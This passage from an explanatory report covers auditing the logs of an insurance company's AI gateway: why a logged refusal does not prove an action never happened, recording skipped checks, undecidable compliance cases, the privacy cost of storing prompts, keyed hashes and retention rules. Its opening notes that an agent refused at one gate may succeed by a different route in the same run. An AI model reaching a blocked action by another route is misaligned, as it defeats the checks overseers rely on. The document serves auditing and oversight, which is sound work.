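| **The log has no matching record** | A lost or suppressed record | A bypass |

A record of a refusal doesn't prove that the action never happened. Wu and colleagues point out that the gate can refuse one attempt while another in the same run succeeds by a different route. An auditor who finds a refused refund in the log should still check whether the bank paid it.

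The company can reduce ambiguous cases by recording when a step doesn't happen. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of log coverage can't distinguish a step that didn't happen from one that happened but wasn't recorded, and suggest that marking the start and end of each step may help. If the gateway had logged "answer aborted before delivery" for some of the 20 calls without an output-check record, the auditor could have closed those cases at once. LMSM makes this kind of record when an answer ends before a scheduled check.

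Some cases can't be decided from the record, so Nian and colleagues add a third result for them, alongside "complied" and "violated". They show that a single missing field can make a case undecidable, however many events the log contains. For example, if a manager must approve every refund and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't decide whether any refund complied.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

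The insurance company's prompts contain diagnoses, bank details and descriptions of accidents. Copying them all into a log creates a second store of that information, often with different access rules. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could search such a log for confidential data, and that giving administrators access to the contents would itself be a serious invasion of privacy.

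Detailed records can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros, citing the law firm Redgrave, says that if the records show Copilot opened files while answering a question, even briefly, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files.

To find skipped checks, an auditor needs only the IDs and time of each call, the name and version of each check, its verdict, and a hash of the text it examined. If the text has the same hash when it is delivered, it is the text that was checked. The hash should include a secret key, because someone could otherwise guess a short prompt, hash the guess and compare the results. Zhu and colleagues similarly limit the details in OpenPort's audit records. The gateway must leave out passwords and access tokens, and for an export of transactions it should record the number of rows, not the transactions.

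Finding wrong verdicts requires the text itself. The company could keep the full text of a small random sample of conversations, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date, but it couldn't review any other conversation after a complaint.

The law may set a minimum retention period for some of these records. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. For systems that assess creditworthiness, that duty applies from December 2027, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*.

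Deleting text from an entry in a hash chain changes the entry's hash, which looks like tampering. The company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its keyed hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's prompt, and the chain will still show that the prompt passed the input check.
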